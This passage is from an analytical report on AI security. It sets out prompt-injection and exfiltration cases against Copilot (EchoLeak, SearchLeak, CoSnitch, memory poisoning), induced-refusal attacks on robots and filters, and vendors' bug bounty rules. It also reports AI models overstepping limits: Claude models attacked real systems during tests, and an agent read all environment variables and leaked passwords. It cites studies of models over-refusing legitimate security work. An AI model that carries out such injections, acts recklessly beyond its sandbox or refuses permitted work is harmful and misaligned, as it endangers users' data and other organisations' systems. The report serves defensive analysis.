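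Such an attack is hard to notice. Alice could check a false answer against another source, but "I don't know" makes no claim she could check, and assistants often give that answer for good reasons.

Attackers can also cause refusals by triggering safety filters. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) generated harmless-looking strings of about 30 characters that made the filter Llama Guard 3 reject over 97 percent of ordinary requests. The attacker first has to insert the string into a template on the user's computer, for example by exploiting a flaw in other software. Someone with that access could also stop the program from running, but refusals would attract less attention. In another experiment, fine-tuning ChatGPT on 20 bad examples made it refuse 78 percent of requests.

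An attacker may even use words that the model ought to heed. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, simulated a household robot whose model receives a picture, a task and a transcript of nearby speech. They added short safety warnings to the transcript, as if from a hidden loudspeaker. Most single warnings rarely stopped the robot, but in longer conversations the attack's success rate reached 98.3 percent. Two different warnings worked better than the same one repeated, because the model treated them as independent evidence. A false report of an overheating motor worked better than one of an approaching child, which the model could check against the picture.

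Steinberg and Gal tried seven protective prompts, and none solved the problem. Those that made the robot ignore false warnings also made it ignore real ones. With some prompts, the robot no longer made an emergency stop but interrupted its task in other ways, such as by repeatedly acknowledging the warning, so it still did not finish the task.

### Availability or integrity

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant receives 1,000 questions in a day that its policy allows it to answer. The server responds to 999 of them within a second, but a planted document causes the assistant to refuse 300 of those. Availability measured by server responses is 99.9 percent, but the staff get answers to only 69.9 percent of their questions.

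The U.S. Code's definition of availability supports the lower figure, because it covers the use of information as well as access to it. The information is still in the collection, but authorised staff cannot get it from the assistant the hospital set up for this purpose. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly classes refusals that attackers provoke as a form of denial of service, along with server overload.

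The argument for calling this an integrity failure is that someone with no authority over the assistant has changed its behaviour, while the service has not run out of any resource. The same method would work just as well to produce other answers. If the blocker had made the assistant claim that no guest ever complained about the hotel, most people would call that a breach of integrity. Making it answer "I don't know" has a different effect but uses the same method. The remedy is also the same, since removing the document would help and adding servers would not.

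Blocked questions also provide a reference output for comparison, which is often missing when checking the integrity of a model's output. Shafran and colleagues compared each response with the one the same system gave without the blocker. A model may recommend hotel A in one run and hotel B in the next, but a refusal is usually easy to tell from an answer. It therefore makes sense to record an integrity failure as the cause and a loss of availability as the consequence. If a security team must choose one label, integrity is more useful because it directs attention to the planted text.

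Before using either label, the team has to establish that the refusal was wrong. Anthropic once published a test string that made Claude refuse, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that other people could also trigger refusals by placing the string in text that Claude would read, though Anthropic had changed this behaviour by May 2026. The blog post *Blocking Claude* describes putting the string into web pages to make Claude end any conversation in which it read them. This was an outage for a user who wanted a summary of such a page, but a form of access control for the page's owner. If a stranger had put the string in a comment on the page, it would have been an attack on both the user and the owner.

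The question of availability also arises when models refuse legitimate requests without any attacker involved. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in defending computer systems. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse legitimate requests that contained attack vocabulary as those that did not, and explaining that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), safety training can cause such errors because models learn to react to harmless phrases that happen to accompany harmful requests.

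*Defensive Refusal Bias* calls the result "safety-induced denial-of-service". The term can apply without an attacker, since a disk that fills up by accident also makes a service unavailable. But if the provider intends to give this help only to verified defenders, refusing everyone else is access control working as planned. The refusal looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing the provider's policy.

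### What limits cost legitimate users

Operators can apply rate limits, token budgets and timeouts to language models much as they do to other services, because none of these controls depends on what a prompt means. A rate limit works better if it counts tokens instead of requests. In the earlier example, 50 accounts could take up half the capacity with one request each. A limit of 5,000 tokens per account per minute would force the attackers to use 100 accounts for the same effect, but it would also interrupt a student whose mathematics problem needs 12,000 tokens.

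Lower limits on the length of each response can also restrict legitimate requests. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, reducing the maximum from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens cut the loss of ordinary throughput from 49.8 to 28.5 percent, but 4,000 tokens is only a third of what the average AIME problem required. It also matters where the limit applies. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a resource-intensive stage from limits on the results that leave it. A maximum length for the visible answer does not limit the hidden reasoning before it.

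A timeout frees the server for other users, but the customer may still have to pay for the tokens generated before it. If a decoy has used up the time, Alice may get no answer, although she would have got a correct one a minute later without the timeout.

A firm spending limit would have stopped the accounting agent long before it reached $50,000, but an attacker can exploit such a limit. If a company allows its agents $50 a day in total, an attacker can shut them all down with fifteen sessions that cost $3.40 each. A separate budget for each task would confine the damage to the tasks under attack.

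For agents, *Persistent Billable State* proposes checking the size and growth of the prompt, the number of repeated calls and the total cost before a tool's result goes back to the model. In replays of 41 recorded attacks, these checks stopped all of them. In live tests, they blocked ten out of ten attacks and let all 20 harmless tasks finish. Those tasks had only four steps each, so the tests did not show how often the limits would interrupt long but legitimate work. Deleting old tool results would also reduce costs, but agents then completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on those results, compared with 10 or 11 when the history was compressed instead. Such safeguards are still rare. In 95 randomly chosen public projects that connect tools to agents, the team found 17 with a relevant limit, and only one of those limited cost.

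None of these controls prevents induced refusals, which are short and quick and use little compute. Steinberg and Gal recommend redesigning the robot so that unverified speech does not go straight to the model that chooses its actions. A warehouse could connect heat sensors and an emergency button directly to the robot's controls. A hidden loudspeaker could then no longer stop the robot, but a bystander too far from the button could not stop it by shouting a warning either.

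## Incidents in deployed products

After a deployed product leaks data, somebody has to find out where the information went and which part of the system let it through. Several well-documented cases involve Microsoft's Copilot assistants, which can search a person's email, calendar and files. Security researchers found three ways to steal data through them. In other incidents, AI products exposed confidential information or entered other people's computers even though no attacker was involved.

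### EchoLeak

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the security firm Aim demonstrated EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that companies use. EchoLeak met the three conditions in Willison's rule by combining a received email, an assistant with access to private files and a way to send data out. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

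The attacker sends an employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot's search may retrieve this email along with internal documents. The email contains instructions for its reader to add the most sensitive information at hand to a web address. Copilot follows them and includes an image with that address in its answer. The employee's browser requests the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker's server. To make retrieval more likely, Aim wrote one long email with sections on common subjects, such as leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each.

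Microsoft had a safeguard at each stage. A classifier screened incoming text for instructions to the assistant, but Aim's email never mentioned AI and read like a request to the employee. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but missed links written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received.

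The gaps in the filter and the Teams service are ordinary software flaws, which engineers can repair without changing the model. The model contributed by following instructions in a stranger's email. Ravia compares the model to a privileged program that an unprivileged program uses to reach protected data, which makes Copilot another confused deputy.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim published its findings in June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) states that Microsoft reportedly began to strip such links and images from external content and added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context. Excluding these messages works whether or not the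 model can recognise an attack, but Copilot then cannot use an email from a customer to answer a question.

### SearchLeak

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), from an employee of the data security firm Varonis, describes an attack that starts with a link to Microsoft's genuine search page for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The link contains the text to search for, which Copilot treated as instructions. An attacker could therefore write a link containing instructions for Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. If the victim clicked the link, Copilot did this with the victim's permissions. Subject lines are worth stealing because they sometimes contain security codes for signing in.

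Two ordinary software flaws then allowed the data to leak. Copilot's software made images in an answer harmless only once the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the text as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The browser's list of approved sites also included Bing, whose image search fetched pictures from any address it received. The attack needed both of these bugs, which Taler calls "classic", and the treatment of the link's text, which Taler calls the new, AI-specific part.

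The AI-specific part was also partly an ordinary software fault. The software presented the link's text as the user's own request, so even a model that perfectly distinguished its user's instructions from everyone else's would have followed it. *When Context Gets Root* describes the same pattern, in which the harness gives an attacker's text too high a rank. The model made the mistake more serious, since an older search engine would only have looked for documents containing the link's words.

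Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the company's public record of the flaw, states that Microsoft has fully mitigated it and that customers don't need to do anything. It doesn't describe how Microsoft mitigated the flaw.

### CoSnitch

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. A link could normally only fill the text box with a prompt, and the user still had to press Enter. Adding an undocumented parameter to the link made Copilot run the prompt immediately. The researchers found the parameter by asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically. Its answer included the parameter in an explanation of why automatic execution was impossible.

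Copilot's answer disclosed an internal detail, but the main flaw was that the software still accepted the parameter, so anyone who guessed its name could have used it.

The data left through a normal feature, Copilot's ability to fetch a web page and summarise it. The attacker's text contained instructions to search the victim's connected Gmail account, add the results to a web address and fetch that address. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. Copilot had permission to read the mail and to fetch web pages, so this part of the attack did not involve a broken filter. The software did not check whether data from the mail was leaving through web requests. Labels such as those in FIDES are meant to make that check possible.

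Varonis also found a way to alter Copilot's permanent memory without a special link. If a user asks Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text in the page can make it save an instruction that affects later conversations. The instruction remains until somebody deletes it from the memory settings, even if the user changes passwords. In one example, the researchers planted the claim that a known software flaw posed no risk.

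The model followed untrusted text, which caused a loss of integrity in the traditional sense. The memory is a stored list, so its owner can open it and find an entry that no authorized person requested. A summary can't be checked this way because it has no correct version to compare it with.

Varonis reported its findings in December 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that the nature of the fix is unknown and speculates that Microsoft told Copilot not to explain its safeguards. That instruction alone would have achieved little, because Varonis has published the parameter.

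### Severity scores

Analysts use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate flaws from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and on the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated none, low or high. Microsoft scores flaws in its own products, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may add its own score. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces both scores for EchoLeak. According to OpenCVE (2026), the NVD had not yet analysed CoSnitch.

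| Flaw | Scored by | Score | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft | 9.3 | high | low | none |
| EchoLeak | NVD | 7.5 | high | none | none |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft | 6.5 | high | none | none |
| SearchLeak | NVD | 7.5 | high | none | none |
| CoSnitch | Microsoft | 8.8 | high | high | high |

All five assessments agree on confidentiality, since private data could reach a stranger, but they differ on integrity. For EchoLeak, Microsoft rated the integrity loss as low and the NVD rated it as none, while Ravia wrote of a "complete compromise of M365 Copilot data integrity". The attack changed the assistant's behaviour without altering any document, and the ratings differ because people disagree about whether that counts as a loss of integrity.

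Microsoft's ratings are also hard to reconcile. The link in SearchLeak changed Copilot's behaviour at least as much as the email in EchoLeak did, yet Microsoft rated SearchLeak's effect on integrity as none. Microsoft rated CoSnitch's effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, although it titled the record "Information Disclosure". The two assessments are otherwise the same, so the ratings for integrity and availability account for the whole difference between SearchLeak's score of 6.5 and CoSnitch's 8.8. The altered memory justifies a rating for integrity, but Varonis described nothing that made Copilot unavailable. Microsoft may have reasoned that someone who can run any prompt in a user's session could also disrupt the user's work.

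Other differences in score have nothing to do with the three properties. For EchoLeak, Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component, which alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6. For SearchLeak, The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026) attributes the 6.5 to Microsoft and the 7.5 to the NVD. The change history in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an entry in another vulnerability database, shows that the higher assessment assumes no action by the victim, which appears to be a mistake because the victim has to click the link. A security team that ranked these flaws by score alone would be comparing scoring decisions as much as damage.

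The scoring system has no separate entry for access control. In all three cases, Copilot used one person's permissions on behalf of another, but the score reflects only the resulting losses. The records also list the causes as older kinds of injection, in which software fails to neutralise "special elements" in text. In SQL injection, such an element might be a quotation mark that ends a value. EchoLeak's email consisted of ordinary sentences, so it had no such element to remove.

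### Emails labelled confidential

A company can label emails confidential and set a rule that Copilot must not process them. In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot was summarising some of them anyway. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a 3 February notice in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A week later, Microsoft was rolling out a fix.

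The software should have withheld the emails before the model saw them. The failure involved no attacker and did not depend on how a model interpreted text. As Office365ITPros points out, testers could easily have checked the rule on a message in the Sent Items folder. After the fix arrived, the article's writer sent a labelled email about an invented project and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

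In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they "weren't already authorized to see", and that its access controls and data protection policies remained intact. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* objects that the question was whether the AI was authorised to process the emails, and that the companies' policies forbade it.

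An access matrix can represent both views if Copilot has its own row. Suppose Dana writes a confidential email about the director's salary, and the matrix allows Dana to read it but not Copilot. If Copilot summarises the email for Dana, no unauthorised person has learned the salary, so confidentiality between people is intact. But Copilot has read an email that the company had forbidden it to read, so access control has failed. Microsoft's assurance is reasonable about confidentiality. The policies remained intact only in the sense that the rules were still in place, because the software did not enforce them.

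Besides determining what Dana may read, the rule helps prevent leaks, because a stranger's instruction cannot make Copilot send out an email it never received. EchoLeak could leak anything in Copilot's context, so a company has good reason to keep some documents out of that context even when the user may read them.

### Credentials exposed by coding agents

Coding agents often run on a developer's computer with the developer's permissions, so they can come across passwords and keys. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reported such a case in November. During a routine code review, an agent could not find its configuration file, so it read all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. It had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and the exposed credentials included passwords for production systems.

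A human programmer looking for a missing file might also read too much. The leak happened because the model chose a poor way to continue and the surrounding system let it read live credentials during a task that may not have needed them. Narrower permissions would have prevented the leak whether the agent made a mistake or followed a malicious instruction.

Credentials can also leak without any decision by the model. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports findings by the security firm Apiiro on Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asks developers to approve its actions, and they can choose not to be asked again. It saves this choice in a local settings file, which can include secrets. Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in settings files that had ended up in public code repositories, and another 1,160 in places such as shared settings,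 older versions of files and saved conversations with agents.

The approval feature is a form of access control because it records what the agent may do. In this incident, that record led to a confidentiality breach. Training the model to handle secrets more carefully would not have helped, because ordinary code wrote the file.

Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reported a larger exposure in September. Coding agents had posted more than 13,000 internal screenshots, some showing billing records, on the code-sharing site GitHub, affecting more than 300 organisations. A filter that looks for passwords in text could easily miss a picture of a billing record, but a rule against publishing to public repositories would cover both the text and the picture.

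### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four of these incidents. The company was testing how well Claude models could carry out cyberattacks and had told the models they were in a simulation. A misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet, so the models attacked real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

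The misconfiguration was an ordinary isolation failure. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's incident in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's model had entered the systems of three companies.

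For the owners of those systems, access control had failed in the classic sense, because a party without permission had got in. The failure does not fit the definition of an attack as a conflict of instructions, because the testers had asked the models to break into computers and no outsider had inserted a contrary instruction. The testers' statement that the targets were simulated was false. Cutting the connection to the internet would have prevented the break-ins, but better separation of instructions from data would not have.

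### Breaches without an attack

Security properties describe results, so confidentiality is lost when a billing record reaches the public against its owner's wishes, whether a thief published it or an agent did while trying to help. Farah could establish the breach the same way in both cases.

The word "attack" implies that someone tried to bring about the result, and Natanzi and Tang accordingly treat attacks as always intentional. Nobody tried to obtain the screenshots or the labelled emails, so those incidents were not attacks. The test incidents are less clear, because the models used an intruder's methods and the owners had to respond as they would to any intruder. But the testers meant to attack only a simulation, so "unauthorised access" is a more accurate description than "an attack by the company".

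Whether an incident was an attack or an accident affects which defences can work. A classifier that looks for malicious instructions could not have caught the failures involving the labelled emails, the settings files or the test environment, because they involved no such instructions. Restricting what software may read, publish or connect to is effective in both cases. For statistics, counting accidental exposures as attacks would overstate how many people are attacking AI products, but they still belong in a count of breaches, which would otherwise understate how often confidential information leaks.

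### Evidence of attacks in the wild

All three Copilot flaws have been demonstrated, but none is known to have been used for theft. GCVE's record lists no known exploitation of EchoLeak, and Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft had no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak. Microsoft lists CoSnitch as not exploited.

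These statements do not rule out theft. CoSnitch remained open for about eight months after Varonis reported it, and its requests looked like Copilot's normal visits to web pages. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so a victim would have had little reason to investigate. Varonis saw no sign of exploitation, but an outside firm can see only a small part of what happens on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft credits three people with finding CoSnitch, one of them its own employee, so others could have found it too.

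Public figures from 2026 do not settle the question. Vulnerability databases publish a daily estimate of the probability that someone will observe exploitation of a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, GCVE gave 7.2 percent for EchoLeak, higher than for about 94 percent of vulnerabilities, and OpenCVE gave 2.2 percent for CoSnitch. These are forecasts, not counts of attacks. Microsoft had already repaired both flaws on its servers, so the same attacks should now fail.

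The theft from METR did happen, but the intruders used a stolen key rather than a prompt injection. The exposures on GitHub were also real, although finding a secret in a public file doesn't show that a criminal used it. These exposures are easy to count because anyone can search public repositories, whereas data stolen through an assistant leaves no such public trace. The larger number of documented accidents therefore doesn't prove that accidents are more common than thefts.

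The choice of cases is another limitation. Aim, Varonis and Apiiro all sell security products. Ravia's account ends by promoting Aim's protection for AI agents, and Varonis' report ends by offering a product demonstration. Microsoft confirmed all three Copilot flaws, so this commercial interest does not make the findings false. But such firms have a reason to study widely used products and publish their most alarming results, and less reason to report that an assistant withstood months of testing. The same firm reported two of the three Copilot attacks, and all three concern one vendor, so they are not evidence of how often other assistants fail.

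When a vendor repairs a flaw on its own servers, others have little to examine. When a vendor distributes a patch, researchers can compare the old and new programs to see what changed. Copilot customers have only Microsoft's description, which does not explain the repair for either SearchLeak or CoSnitch. Three days after Microsoft had fixed CoSnitch, OpenCVE's automatically generated advice was still to install an update or consider blocking the service, although there was no update for customers to install.

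Failures that vendors do not classify as vulnerabilities are harder still to track. Microsoft announced the problem with labelled emails in a service notice, so a search limited to numbered vulnerabilities could miss it. Such a search could also miss reports that vendors rejected. Office365ITPros called for a post-incident report explaining whether the error had always existed or came from a later change. Without that information, a company cannot tell how long Copilot had been processing its confidential emails before the first customer noticed.

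## How vendors and researchers decide what is a vulnerability

Many software companies invite outsiders to report security flaws, and some pay for the reports through bug bounty programmes. A programme's rules specify which reports qualify, so they indicate what the company treats as a vulnerability when money and engineers' time are at stake. The rules are imperfect evidence, because a company may fix a flaw it does not pay for, or exclude a kind of attack mainly because testing it would disrupt the service.

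### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft ranks reported flaws on a severity scale, which it extended to AI in 2023. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* treats an attacker's ability to insert text into a prompt as a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does, for example by making it perform a different task, and the effect reaches someone other than the attacker. When only the attacker sees the manipulated answer, Microsoft treats the problem as an ordinary bug. It assigns a higher severity if other users see the answer or if the answer influences decisions that affect them.

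By late 2024, the rating depended more on what the attacker could achieve. Microsoft then classified prompt injection as follows:

| What the injection allows | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stealing another user's data or taking privileged actions for that user, who does not have to do anything | critical |
| The same, but the user has to do something, such as click | important |
| Only influencing the model's output | content-related issue, assessed separately |

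On this scale, EchoLeak would be critical and SearchLeak important, because SearchLeak's victim had to click a link. The last row covers the hidden sentence on hotel B's website that makes Alice's assistant recommend the hotel more often. The attacker has manipulated an answer that somebody else sees, which could have counted as a vulnerability under the 2023 reasoning, but the later table classes it as a content issue.

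Microsoft has a separate category for information that an attacker infers by querying a model. A report counts only if the attacker can become sufficiently confident in the inference, and the severity rating depends on how confidential the information is. In the late 2024 version, Microsoft rated finding out that a confidential record was in the training data as moderate, reconstructing the record as important, and copying a confidential model from its answers as critical.

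Extracting another user's confidential input was also important, but extracting the system prompt was out of scope, even if the prompt contained a password. In effect, the rule gives every user the right to read the system prompt.

Other flaws fit existing categories. Stealing a model's parameters from a badly configured storage account is information disclosure, altering the stored parameters is tampering, and making a model respond slowly is denial of service. Microsoft therefore applies the old properties unchanged to the system around the model and adds categories only for attacks made through the model itself.

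### What Microsoft pays for

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, offers between $100 and $30,000 for flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. These are some of the maximum awards for complete reports:

| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
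| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inferential information disclosure | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Microsoft pays a tenth of these amounts for an incomplete report. If a report fits several categories, Microsoft pays the highest of their awards, so a researcher who uses a prompt injection to steal email may be able to claim the higher rate for ordinary information disclosure.

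Microsoft does not explain why it pays a third less for critical flaws that expose inferred information. The uncertainty of inference would be a weak reason, because the classification already excludes inferences an attacker could not rely on. The difference also did not apply in a bounty event for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026, when Microsoft offered up to $8,000 for a critical flaw of either kind.

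Microsoft normally pays nothing for four kinds of report: prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker, attempts to obtain the system prompt, denial of service, and problems with content. It examines each report individually, so exceptions are possible. It has a separate route for reporting harmful content.

In September 2025, Microsoft also removed "model manipulation" from the award table. Its only stated reason was to match the table to its severity classification. The category covered attacks during training, such as adding poisoned data to plant a backdoor. Outside researchers would have struggled to demonstrate such an attack anyway, because they would have had to tamper with the training of a real model. A data supplier could still plant a harmful backdoor.

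Because the rules require a demonstrated impact, vendors can judge the same weakness differently depending on how much of an attack the researcher shows. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes how its author reported in January 2024 that Copilot was vulnerable to ASCII smuggling, a way of hiding data in characters that do not appear on the screen. Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. In February, the researcher submitted a complete attack that used the technique to steal sales data, and Microsoft opened an internal case three days later. A company that waits for researchers to demonstrate a complete attack avoids spending time on harmless oddities, but it may leave a useful technique available to attackers.

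### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google distinguishes vulnerabilities from abuse risks, which its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define as product features that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses them in an unexpected way. A vulnerability requires a repair, but abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", so Google keeps the feature and tries to prevent people from exploiting it at scale.

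*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate reward programme for Google's AI products in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks but covers several possible results of a prompt injection, including changing a victim's account, leaking sensitive information without the user's approval, and persistently manipulating the victim's AI environment. The highest basic reward is $20,000, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that bonuses can raise it to $30,000.

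Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives practical reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty program. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess, and their number may be unlimited. Google also rewards only the first person to report a flaw, and duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify because differently worded prompts don't point to a shared line of code, as two reports of an SQL injection may. These difficulties in handling jailbreaks as bugs do not show that jailbreaks are harmless.

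OpenAI has separate programmes for security and safety. OpenAI (2026) introduced the Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that pose a real risk even if they do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers text from a third party that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. Reports of users gaining access to data or functions beyond their permissions belong in the security programme. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes invites researchers to look for particular kinds privately.

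The 50 percent threshold lets OpenAI's staff confirm a report quickly, but it excludes attacks that would matter in practice. If an attacker emailed an injection that works 10 percent of the time to 1,000 people who use the same assistant, about 100 of the attempts would succeed. That attack is serious for a company deciding whether to deploy the assistant, even though its success rate is far below the threshold.

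Anthropic limits its security bounty to infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) and denial of service. Anthropic also treats some risks as the user's responsibility. For example, if a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking each time, the agent can change any file in its working directory, and other software may then execute that file. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability, because the user chose the setting.

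GitHub lists prompt injection against its own coding agent as ineligible. To qualify, a report has to show that the agent reached something outside its assigned repository, or that its changes took effect without the required review. This rule is the easiest to check, because GitHub can compare the agent's actions with its assignment and does not have to interpret the text that prompted them.

| | Injection by a third party | Jailbreaks | Denial of service |
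|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Copilot | accepted if it has a security impact on another user | normally excluded | excluded |
| Google, AI programme | accepted only for certain results | excluded | accepted if persistent |
| OpenAI, safety programme | accepted if it works at least half the time | excluded, apart from private campaigns | not listed |
| Anthropic, security programme | not mentioned by name | excluded, but covered by another programme | excluded |

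### Rewards for jailbreaks

Some of the same companies pay for jailbreaks under different rules. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets forbidden answers to many different questions. Anthropic seeks jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats, and gives accepted participants a set of questions to test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all five of its biology questions.

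These programmes avoid the administrative problems that Google describes. The questions are fixed, so the company can check whether a jailbreak works, and a technique that works on all of them is rarer than a prompt that elicits one rude answer. The harm would also fall on people other than the person typing. They need not be users of the service, which may be why a programme meant to protect users does not cover harm to them.

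0DIN, a bounty programme that covers models from several companies, pays for findings that the vendors' own security programmes exclude. It offers $100 for a system prompt, $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak, and $15,000 for learning a model's parameters. The low prices suggest that ordinary jailbreaks and system prompts are easy to obtain or of little value, but 0DIN still considers them worth paying for.

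### The policies of 264 vendors

The largest companies may not be typical. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that the market research firm Gartner lists in nine categories of AI products. They searched the companies' websites, bounty platforms and standard security contact files, found 168 policies or contact notices, and sorted the passages about AI by topic. Two researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

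They found that 36 percent of the companies had no public way to report a vulnerability, while 40 percent paid for reports. Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI vulnerabilities at all. Piao and colleagues distinguish three profiles:

- Proactive companies (17 percent) clarify which AI problems they want to hear about, though some direct them to a separate channel without a reward.
- Silent companies (44 percent) have a reporting channel but have not adapted their policies to AI.
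- Restrictive companies (39 percent) refuse reports about AI or, in 96 of 103 cases, have no reporting channel at all.

A vendor may fix AI vulnerabilities even if its policy does not mention them. The policy of Cursor, which makes a programming tool, did not mention them, but the company had fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code.

Among the policies that mention AI, a problem's chance of acceptance depends strongly on how the policy describes it:

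| Type of problem | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Data access, authorisation or authentication | 19 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The first row combines three types, so a company may appear in it more than once. Companies agree most when their policies name a traditional security goal and least when they name a technique or a kind of text. The same event can fit both kinds of description. If a jailbreak gave a user access to another customer's files, a company that excludes jailbreaks would probably still accept it as an authorisation failure.

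This supports the view that the old properties still apply, at least to results that someone can observe outside the model. But the evidence is thinner than one would expect from the number 264, because the table is based on 48 companies and only seven of their policies mention hallucination. Companies may also include data access only because their older policies did.

Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for exclusion, seven considered the behaviour normal for a model, and five said they could not reproduce reports. Only two said they could not patch the problem. Red Hat gives the inability to patch as a reason not to call prompt injection a regular vulnerability, but it is evidently not the main reason in the industry.

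Piao and colleagues also found that 33 programmes publish prices for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty use the same prices as for other flaws, nine pay more than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four pay less, so Microsoft's lower rate for inferred information is not a general rule. The survey ends in August 2025, before Google introduced its AI programme and OpenAI its safety bounty, so the share of companies with explicit rules may have grown since.

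### Four rejected Copilot reports

Piao and colleagues review earlier research which found that people who look for bugs are consistently frustrated by slow replies, limited feedback and disagreements about how serious a flaw is. With language models, the disagreement may be about whether a flaw exists.

In January 2026, the engineer John Russell publicised four problems in Copilot that Microsoft had declined to accept as vulnerabilities, according to a summary by the security consultancy TecnetOne. Russell had used direct and indirect prompt injection to expose Copilot's system prompt. He had uploaded forbidden types of file by encoding them as base64 text and having Copilot reconstruct them. He had also executed commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

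Microsoft argued that Russell had not crossed a security boundary, because the effects were limited to the user's own session and nobody had gained additional privileges or unauthorised access to data. The blog HackingPassion quotes Microsoft's conclusion that the reports "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". Russell replied that the behaviour was a failure of Microsoft's checks rather than an unavoidable property of language models, since Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs.

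If Claude refuses the inputs, Microsoft could probably have prevented the behaviour, which weakens any claim that it is inherent in the technology. But Microsoft also argued that the behaviour affected nobody else, and Claude's refusal would not refute that.

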